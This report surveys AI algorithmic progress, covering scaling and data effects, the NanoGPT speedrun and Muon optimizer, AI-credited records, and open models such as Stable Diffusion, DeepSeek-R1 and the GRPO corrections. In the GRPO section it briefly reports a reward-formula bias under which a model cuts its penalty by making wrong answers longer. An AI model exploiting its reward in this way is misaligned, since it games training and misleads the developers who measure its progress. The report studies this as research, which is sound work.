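If a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, researchers can separate its contribution from that of bigger computers. But the proportion the transformer saves grows with scale. It was a moderate improvement at the scale of Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments and an enormous one at the scale used in 2023, and this growth required no change to the idea itself. Part of what earlier studies counted as a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been one idea becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips.

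Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of models that use the same methods every year but more and more compute. The models are mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they keep a constant twofold advantage. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method the researcher chooses for comparison.

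An extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how the value of better methods can depend on computing power. Suppose A is the quality of the available methods, T is the training compute, and capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. With A at 10 and T at 4, capability is 16. Raising A to 100 leaves it at 16, while raising T to 10 lifts it to 100, even with the original methods. If progress worked this way, a new method could add nothing until training compute increased, and there would be no good answer to what share of the progress came from ideas.

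Developers with less computing power would also gain less from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which is tiny by current standards, methods improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law implies for hardware. Small experiments can also fail to reveal ideas that help only at large scale, which is one reason a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit research.

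Even so, methods might keep improving if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that because companies kept scaling up, researchers may have found methods that suit large scale and had little reason to look for others. Ho adds that models improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain this more easily than old ideas becoming more valuable with scale.

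### Data and discarded ideas

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that newer models do better mainly because developers train them on better data. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Alibaba's later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, written to improve the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 retains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures this.

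Patel and Han tested the claim directly by training small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and included the changes in architecture and settings that researchers had published in between. The text collections ran from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to pick useful pages from a much larger web crawl. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In the largest training runs, which used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the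 compute.

The two gains multiply to 44, but replacing both the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data gave only about a 15-fold improvement over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain was smaller than expected from the separate gains.

The ratio between data and recipes may not hold for large models. A small model can store little, so it needs more consistently useful text than a large one, which can take in plenty of mediocre text. Patel and Han also think their test undervalues the recipes. Many changes to the architecture do little for efficiency but keep training from breaking down as the model and the computing cluster grow. If so, researchers' small adjustments made more computing power usable, and a test on small models would show little of that benefit.

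All these experiments retest methods that were already popular. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google, is a better guide to how many ideas fail. By then researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, usually reporting an improvement. Narang's team rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and tested them on the same tasks. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or developed in that same codebase, which suggests that many published gains depended on details of the original software.

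The family of activation functions that includes SwiGLU was among the proposals that helped, but SwiGLU saved only about 15% of the compute in a later test by Gundlach and colleagues. The typical proposal therefore achieved nothing, and even successful ones brought small gains. Community iteration and in-house iteration both produce a lot of discarded work. Research organisations spend much of their money finding out which ideas fail, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of models.

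Developers also choose their training data by trial and error, in tests on small models. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that automated researchers could run many such tests. If so, AI could speed up a kind of work that has produced much past progress, without having an idea as original as the transformer. But people chose the filters in Patel and Han's experiment, and there is a limit to how much filtering a fixed stock of web pages can help.

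### The faster rise since 2024

Ho and colleagues also used their combined scale to look for a change in the pace of progress. They fitted two successive straight lines to the leading models' scores, and the best fit put the break between them at April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, almost twice as fast. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart.

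The test is prone to false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and the 1.95-fold rise in the real data falls just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had set. But METR's measurements, which use a separate set of tasks, also suggest acceleration. METR measures task length by the hours a skilled human would need, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it is estimated to complete half the time. The horizon had been doubling every seven months, but the doubling time fell to around four months in 2024.

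Ho and colleagues think reasoning models are the likely cause. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024. Every model that advanced the frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

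The dates don't quite match, since April is five months before o1. A sudden jump could explain this, because a steep line drawn through the later scores and extended backwards meets the earlier line before the jump. But models without this training were also improving faster than before. Capability rose from 1.67 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, to 1.97 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is nearly 0.5 units a year, already above the old trend. Two models from one company are weak evidence, but reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation.

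*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, explains how reinforcement learning could raise the pace of progress without faster growth in computing budgets. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can use ten times as much of it and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half of the training compute, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. On this view, companies found a new use for computing power that they could at first scale up with little extra compute, and the pace should fall back when that is no longer possible. The post predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027.

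According to the post, the philosopher Toby Ord argues instead that recent models do better mainly because they use more computing power for each answer. The usual accounting leaves out that computing power because it counts only training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made the model substantially more expensive to run. If Ord is right, part of what looks like an improvement in methods is extra computing power that developers or their customers pay for when the model is used.

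The slowdown had not appeared by the spring of 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Anthropic's Claude Mythos on the faster trend that began in 2024. Anthropic's own index shows a further rise in its pace, which may have other causes.

AI-assisted research is a poor explanation for why the pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024. AI systems could not yet do much of the research, and coding agents were not in wide use. Cunningham and colleagues note that even in February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. People devised reinforcement learning for reasoning and decided to spend computing power on it. OpenAI developed its version in-house, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a comparable method that others could copy.

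## The NanoGPT speedrun and the Muon optimizer

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time. Its log lists the contributor and date of every record. Entrants all use the same text and the same eight chips, so the contest measures gains from changing the method, not from better data or more computing power.

Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, founded the contest in 2024. Its starting point was a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The program took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. By June 2026 the record was 79.7 seconds, and on 11 June the company Recursive announced a time of 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as Karpathy's program.

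### The rules

An entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on text that the model has not seen, which means that the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a typical probability of e<sup>−3.28</sup>, or about 1 in 27. Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) allows any change that follows three rules. Entrants must not change the stream of training or test text, and they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target. The third rule, which Jordan added after the 21st record, bans extra compiler settings that save a few seconds but can take half an hour to prepare.

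The rule on data has excluded one fast run. In January 2025 an entrant reached 2.77 minutes, well ahead of the record at the time, by splitting the text into tokens differently. Jordan lists the run as notable but not as a record.

The speedrun has all three practices that Donoho considers essential: public data, public code and an agreed score. It is also cheap to enter, so almost anyone with the skill can test a change to the best existing program. At a 2024 price of $3.44 an hour for each H100, an 80-second run costs about 60 cents, plus a few dollars for the minutes of compiling beforehand.

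Checking still sometimes fails. Records 22 to 25 changed only the software, so Jordan did not require statistical tests. The holder of record 24 then ran them and found that records 23 and 24, and very probably the other two, had an average loss of 3.281, just above the target. Jordan let all four stand because he suspected one of his own adjustments had caused the error.

### Five records of different kinds

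| Record | Kind of change | Contributors | Time before and after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, October 2024 | Optimizer | Jordan, Jeremy Bernstein | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 6.5 min |
| 5, October 2024 | Architecture | Grad62304977, Jordan | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 7.1 min |
| 12, November 2024 | Attention | KoszarskyB | 7.2 → 5.03 min | 2.2 min |
| 26, July 2025 | Data handling | classiclarryd | 2.896 → 2.863 min | 2.0 s |
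| 27, July 2025 | Low-level code | byronxu99 | 2.863 → 2.817 min | 2.8 s |

Record 3 introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's parameters. Record 5 combined several network changes that other researchers had already published, including a different activation function and a way to keep the numbers inside the attention layers at a steady size. Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on earlier ones.

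Record 12 replaced the attention code with FlexAttention, a new tool in the PyTorch software library that computes only the links between tokens that the designer selects. The entrant lengthened the passages from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000, and training time fell by 30%. METR's (2026) analysis of the log notes that the library is sophisticated but that the entrant's contribution was essentially to adopt it. The log lists only the person who submitted the record, so it omits most of the people behind this gain.

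For record 26, the entrant aligned training passages with the beginnings of documents, so less computation was wasted on text that started mid-sentence. The entrant also lengthened the final phase of training, in which the adjustments to the model shrink. Record 27 came from speeding up a matrix multiplication inside Muon. The result is symmetric, so the chip can compute half of it and copy the rest.

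The later savings were small in absolute terms, but 2.8 seconds was still 1.6% of the remaining time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Ten machine learning changes saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about 9.

Over the whole contest, engineering may have mattered less. Hans Gundlach's *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that almost all the speed-up came from doing fewer arithmetic operations, and that everything else, such as faster software, contributed only a factor of 1.1. Gundlach asked AI models to estimate the operations from the logs, and his figure of 1.1 looks slightly low, because two PyTorch upgrades and one switch to lower numerical precision together account for a factor of about 1.18 in the logged times. With either figure, most of the speed-up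 came from changes to the method.

### How much came from new ideas

METR classified all 77 records up to March 2026, by which point the record time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A record counts as imported if the entrant directly applied a technique from a paper or library, adapted if the entrant modified it significantly, and invented if the core idea originated in the speedrun. Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ones for 3.0-fold and invented ones for 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, their shares are roughly 55%, 32% and 14%. Muon's first record accounts for about half of the invented share.

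The boundaries between the categories are uncertain. A METR researcher classified the records with the help of an AI coding agent and counted only one of the first 20 as invented. That group leaves out record 4, which refined Muon a week after its debut. Including it would raise the share of new ideas to about 17%. Even under a generous classification, most of the gain came from ideas that people had published elsewhere.

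At first, entrants were largely catching up, drawing on five years of published improvements to speed up Karpathy's program, which followed a 2019 design. The first 20 records took eight months and made training 15 times as fast. The next 57 took fourteen months and only doubled the speed, although a third of them used ideas invented in the speedrun. The 31-fold gain in under two years is therefore a poor measure of how fast the field produces new methods. Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this small scale improved about 1.6-fold a year, measured from the original GPT-2 in 2019.

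The log also shows that one or two people did much of the work at any one time. METR counted 36 contributors, but Jordan's name is on every record from the 2nd to the 10th, and classiclarryd's is on nine of the 20 records from the 22nd to the 41st.

### How Muon works

After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient, which shows for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter adjustments. The simplest rule moves every parameter a small step against its gradient. Adam, whose variant AdamW has been the standard choice for language models, handles each parameter separately, averaging its recent gradients to smooth out noise and then dividing that average by their typical size.

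Most parameters in a transformer belong to matrices, tables of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another. Muon treats each matrix as a whole. It first updates a running total M of the gradients G:

M ← μM + G

Here μ is slightly below 1, so older gradients gradually fade. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Muon "orthogonalises" the update matrix, which means it keeps the patterns but makes all their strengths roughly equal to 1. It then multiplies the result by a learning rate and subtracts it from the layer's parameters.

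A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how Muon differs from Adam. Suppose M has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). It combines two patterns, one of strength 10 that responds to the sum of the inputs and one of strength 0.1 that responds to their difference. If recent gradients were steady, Adam scales all four numbers to about 1, so the update contains only the first pattern. Muon gives both patterns a strength of 1, which produces the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

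Computing the patterns exactly would take too long. Muon instead shrinks the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, and then applies a formula five times that changes each strength s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.01 goes to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. A strength of 0.5 ends at 0.77. Two patterns that differed fifty-fold are now almost equal. The computer doesn't have to find them individually, because it can apply the formula to the whole matrix with ordinary multiplications, which are what GPUs do best. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, Muon adds less than 2% to the training time in the speedrun and needs less memory than Adam.

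Nobody has fully established why this helps. In the 2024 post that introduced Muon, Jordan speculated that a few strong patterns dominate ordinary updates, leaving too little of each step for weaker patterns that also matter for learning. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse gave a more mathematical argument. If an update may stretch any input to the layer by at most a fixed amount, then for small steps the orthogonalised gradient lowers the loss more than any other allowed update.

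METR classifies Muon as invented, but it builds on earlier work. In 2018, Google researchers published Shampoo, an optimizer that also treats each matrix as a whole. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalised gradients in 2022 using the slow exact method. Bernstein and Newhouse then proposed the fast approximation as a way to compute Shampoo's updates, and Bernstein sent Jordan their draft. Jordan worked out many of the details by experiment in an earlier speed contest for image recognition. Someone else might have combined these parts before long, but the contest let Jordan show quickly that the combination worked.

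### From a speed record to Kimi K2

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. The times in the log give a factor of 1.26 for Muon's first record and 1.41 with the following week's refinements. All three figures are for a model with 124 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading models.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, adapted Muon to larger models and published the results in *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). It made two main changes. First, it added weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero at each step and keeps them from growing too large over a long run. Second, it corrected for the shape of each matrix. After orthogonalisation, the entries in an update with A rows and B columns have a typical size of 1/√max(A, B), so larger matrices get smaller adjustments. In a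 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the typical adjustment is 1/64. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B), which brings every matrix to about the step size that AdamW uses. PyTorch, which now includes Muon, offers this correction as an option so that developers can keep the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW.

With these changes, Moonshot reported that Muon needed only about 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss. It used the method to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, and then Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. At that size, some attention scores grew so large that they could destabilise training, so Moonshot scaled down the parameters responsible whenever a score passed a threshold. It reported that training on 15.5 trillion tokens then ran without any sudden jumps in the loss.

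METR also lists GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, among the large models trained with Muon. Muon went from record 3 to Kimi K2 in nine months. Its spread depended on publication at each step, which let Moonshot build on Jordan's code and other companies build on Moonshot's corrections. Other ideas from the speedrun have also been adopted elsewhere. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says that many recent improvements to nanochat, his open program for training small chatbots, originated there.

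### Disputes over Muon's advantage

Claims about new optimizers are distrusted because researchers often tune their own method carefully and run its rival with standard settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford University tried to remove this bias by thoroughly tuning all ten optimizers they compared, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best ones, including Muon, all treated each matrix as a whole. They were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. If that trend continued, they would have little advantage at the scale of Kimi K2.

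For small models, the Stanford result agrees well with the speedrun. Jordan has argued that the contest also guards against weak baselines, because anyone who thinks AdamW would do as well with better tuning can enter it and take the record. Muon was still part of the record program in May 2026. But this argument applies only to models of the contest's size, and the dispute is about larger ones.

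In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Shikai Qiu and colleagues offered a possible explanation for Muon's shrinking advantage. They found that the best learning rate and weight decay change with model size. When they adjusted these settings by suitable rules, Muon remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong rules the advantage quickly disappeared. Both studies tested models a tiny fraction of Kimi K2's size, so neither shows whether Moonshot's near-twofold saving holds at that scale. A direct test would require training a model that large twice, once with each optimizer.

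Jordan and colleagues cite work by the company Essential AI that found Muon works especially well with large batches. Large batches let a developer spread training over more chips and finish sooner, so a company could prefer Muon even if it saved little compute. Moonshot's and Zhipu's choice of Muon is therefore evidence, though indirect, that it saves compute at scale.

How much credit Muon deserves for the pace of progress depends on the size of its advantage. If methods improve efficiency threefold a year, a 1.1-fold saving is worth about one month of progress, a 1.4-fold saving nearly four months, and a twofold saving, the most favourable estimate, between seven and eight months. Muon, the speedrun's most successful invention, is therefore worth less than a year of ordinary progress.

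### Records credited to AI systems

METR found four records, among the 77 it examined, that credit an AI system. Each shares the credit with a person.

| Record | AI system | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster communication between chips, better control of skip connections |
| 60 | Locus | Combined steps in calculating the loss |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in low-level code |
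| 72 | Station | Changed the learning rate and began with shorter passages |

Record 32, which cut the time by about 1.9 seconds, dates from September 2025. AI systems therefore share credit for at most three 2026 records in METR's count, which ends in April, and have sole credit for none. METR rates all four AI contributions as shallow or moderate and traces their ideas to existing work, but says recent human records look much the same. Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

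The log does not show how closely people directed these systems, how much computing power they used, or how many of their attempts failed. Nor does it show AI assistance in records that people submit under their own names. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by Yale students of their submission in May, describes one such case in unusual detail. The students took ideas from recent papers, research sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the leaderboard of another contest. They tried a couple of dozen groups of changes, and most made the result worse. Several new optimizers failed because they rely on slow averages that need more steps than the run contains. The speedrun therefore excludes optimizers that might still be useful in longer training.

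The students' one success came from a published technique called Exclusive Self-Attention. Attention passes on some information about a token that the network's shortcuts already carry, and the technique removes the duplicate information. When the students removed all of it in three layers, every run narrowly missed the target. They then let the network learn how much to remove in each part of six layers, which added 36 parameters. The loss fell enough for them to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps and save about 0.6 seconds. Without the technique, the shorter run missed the target. People chose what to test and what to keep, so this was AI-assisted research.

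The other contest was OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026 with a million dollars in computing credits. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model that fit in 16 megabytes. They built on one another's programs, as speedrunners do. On the last day simonbissonnette (2026), in *Record*, combined two earlier entries with new training schedules and claimed a score of 1.0576 bits per byte, where lower is better. The accepted record was 1.0611. Another entrant borrowed an attention component from the speedrun. The entries carry their submitters' usernames, which do not show how much of the work an agent did.

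Recursive's June announcement makes a stronger claim about automation than any of the four shared records. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Recursive, 2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next idea. Wang (2026) lists the system's time as 77.34 seconds, a 3% improvement on the record. This would be automated research as Recursive describes it, but Recursive also built the system.

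Other groups use the contest to test agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether they can reproduce past records. Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, had agents compete on a separate track for optimizers, which counts training steps instead of seconds. In May 2026 its agents reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. By August, people had retaken the lead with 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then reported 153 runs in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, and no agent found a fundamentally new method.

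## Open models: what outside developers and users contributed

When a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Outsiders can adapt the model, for example by teaching it to draw a particular person or by shrinking it to fit on a laptop. These adaptations can be very useful without helping anyone build a more capable model. Outsiders can also use the model to develop better training methods, which may improve the best models.

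### Stable Diffusion and its add-ons

In August 2022, the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had developed with researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway. Training took about 150,000 hours of chip time, but the finished model ran on an ordinary gaming computer. OpenAI and Google had comparable image generators, but outsiders could not modify them. Much of what people then did with Stable Diffusion relied on three techniques.

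Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original model untouched and stores a small correction to it. The developer freezes a matrix of parameters W, trains two narrow matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has only four columns and A only four rows, together they contain 8,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. A LoRA file for Stable Diffusion can therefore be a few megabytes, while the full model is several gigabytes. Users could collect hundreds of these files and combine several to make one picture. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft devised LoRA for language models in 2021, and a developer named Simo Ryu applied it to Stable Diffusion in December 2022.

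DreamBooth teaches a model to draw a specific subject, such as the user's dog, from three to five photographs. The user pairs the photographs with a phrase containing a rare word, such as "a sks dog", and training continues until the model links that word to that dog. To stop the model from making every dog look like the user's, the software also trains it on pictures of ordinary dogs that the model generated beforehand. Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google and Boston University published the method in August 2022. They built it for Google's Imagen, which the public could not download, but within weeks an outside programmer rebuilt it for Stable Diffusion.

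ControlNet lets a user control the layout of a generated picture with an outline, a depth map or a stick figure. Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala at Stanford University published it in February 2023. They froze the original network, copied about half of it, and trained the copy to use the outline. The copy feeds into the original through layers whose parameters start at zero, so at first it has no effect and cannot damage the model's existing abilities. Stability AI had made its own depth-controlled model with a large computing cluster and over 12 million training images. Zhang's team trained a ControlNet for the same task in five days, with one consumer graphics card and 200,000 images. When they asked 12 people to tell the two models' pictures apart, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

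Users shared their variants on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site that opened in November 2022 and displays sample pictures and ratings. They also merged models by averaging their parameters. People kept the variants whose pictures they liked, but they had no agreed score of the kind that Donoho thinks a field needs.

Some of this work reached company products. In 2023, Stability AI released small ControlNet-style add-ons for its next large model. Black Forest Labs, a company founded by several of Stable Diffusion's creators, began selling outline and depth controls for its FLUX models in 2024. Adobe added a similar feature to its Firefly generator that copies the layout of a reference picture, but the similarity does not show that Adobe used ControlNet's method. Apple uses LoRA in the language model on its phones, though the credit belongs more to Microsoft's paper than to anyone who worked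 on Stable Diffusion.

Researchers at two large companies and a university therefore came up with the three main ideas. Outside developers adapted two of them for a model that people could use, and users made and sorted a huge number of variants. ControlNet gave the model a new ability at low cost. Most of the variants, such as a LoRA for one cartoon character, only specialised the model in a style or subject and did not help anyone train a better image generator.

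### DeepSeek-R1 and the groups that corrected it

Outsiders came closer to advancing the frontier after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described how it was trained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1.

The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program awards each one a reward r for being correct and following the required format. The training software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

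A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

GRPO makes the tokens in answers with a positive A more likely and the tokens in other answers less likely. It simplifies PPO, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer should be, while GRPO uses the group's average instead.

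DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a pre-trained model, without showing it worked solutions at this stage. Over 10,400 steps, the model produced about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the answers from this version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the researchers added a few thousand readable examples, a reward for sticking to one language, a round of training on selected answers, and more reinforcement learning that took account of human preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam. People chose the questions, the rewards and every training stage, although DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's improvement as "self-evolution".

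DeepSeek published R1's parameters and general recipe, but not its training data or code. Within days Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, began a public project to rebuild what was missing. *Open R1* describes the goal as letting everybody reproduce R1 and build on it. By February the project had released 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), another group applied the R1-Zero recipe to various open models.

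DeepSeek's result was hard to replicate exactly. In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a team from the Chinese company ByteDance and two universities applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and reached 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same starting model. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and added its own corrections one by one.

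| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| + penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

The second correction changes clipping, which limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2%, while one at 90% is effectively unrestricted. The model's outputs therefore soon narrow to a few patterns. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, which lets an unlikely token become almost 12 times as probable over ten rounds, instead of 6 times.

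The last correction reduces wasted work. If all 16 answers to a question are right, each answer's score equals the group's average, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The team discarded such questions and drew new ones until the batch was full.

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the final lead over DeepSeek's 47% amounts to about one problem, and some of the smaller steps in the table may be noise. The overall rise from 30% to 50% is much less likely to be. The corrected method needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's, but each step involves generating extra answers, so it did not necessarily halve the computing power. The team also released its code and 17,000 problems. It had used a language model to rewrite many of the problems so that the answer was a whole number that software could check, which was a small piece of AI-assisted research.

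That same month, Zichen Liu and colleagues identified two biases in standard GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The first comes from averaging over the tokens in each answer. A wrong answer ten times as long gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so the model can reduce the penalty by making wrong answers longer. The second comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. With rewards of 1 or 0, the division multiplies every A in a group of 16 answers by about 4 if one answer is correct, but by 2 if eight are.

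Liu's team removed both terms and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". In a test on a small model, wrong answers became much shorter. This suggests that a flaw in the formula can cause part of the growth in answer length. DeepSeek had presented such growth in R1-Zero as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer.

In March 2025, all three groups published changes to how GRPO weights tokens in long answers. If any one group had not existed, the field would probably have lost a few weeks at most. This was fast community iteration, although several participants worked for large companies.

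The corrections reached a commercial developer's proprietary model within three months. In June 2025 the French company Mistral described its first two reasoning models in *Magistral* (2025). It trained them with GRPO, adopted the higher clipping limit from *DAPO*, and weighted tokens equally across each group of answers. Like Yu and colleagues, it dropped the penalty for drifting from the original model, partly because calculating it took too much computing power. Mistral released the smaller model and kept the larger one closed.

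These groups improved a training method, which contributes more to progress than adapting a finished model. But they did not produce a frontier model. The corrected version of Qwen2.5-32B, at 50%, was still far behind R1.

### Two million models on Hugging Face

R1 and Stable Diffusion are exceptional cases. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied what people ordinarily do with open models, using records of all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. Of the original model's 18 children, 13 are quantisations, which store the same parameters less precisely to save memory. The other five are fine-tunes, which have been trained further, and only two of those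 have descendants.

FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs, had the most models derived directly from it. Many model family trees are shallow, with many people modifying the same original, but some extend nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues then compared related models, treating each model's descriptive tags as its DNA. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. But siblings, models derived from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If their tags had changed randomly and independently, each sibling should have stayed closer to the parent. The pattern makes sense if people keep making the same changes. For example, a parent may list eight languages while both its children list only English.

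The researchers found that descendant models tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to move towards English. About 15% of parent–child pairs had different licences, usually because the child's was more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Children's documentation was about half as long as their parents', and around 30% of derivative models had documentation described as automatically generated.

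The study is good evidence of very large-scale variation. It is much weaker evidence of selection for quality, because the researchers compared the models' tags and documents, not their parameters or performance. Software that writes the same tags for every fine-tune could also explain part of the resemblance between siblings. The trees rely on uploaders to name the parent, and they treat different sizes of the same company's model as separate families. A fortieth-generation model may be better than its ancestor, worse, or just smaller. The trends do show that people favour variants that are convenient to use and share, but this need not make the next generation of models more capable.

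### How far open models trail closed ones

If outside work contributed a lot to the frontier, open models might stay close to it. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models on its capability index, the ECI, for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the open models trailed by four months, slightly more than the three-month average from January 2023 to October 2025.

This figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. The index is uncertain, so Epoch AI refitted it many times on resampled benchmark scores. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous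 November.

Other measurements give a similar or larger gap:

- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. This counts the delay only on the day an open model appears, whereas Epoch AI's average also includes the wait for the next one.
- Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, puts the gap on the ECI at roughly three to seven months since R1. It warns that such tests run every model in a simple standard set-up, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.
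- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, published in October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.
- The forum post *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The result on private benchmarks is the main reason to think the true gap is wider than four months. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. A gap of four to eight months is therefore more plausible than one of exactly four.

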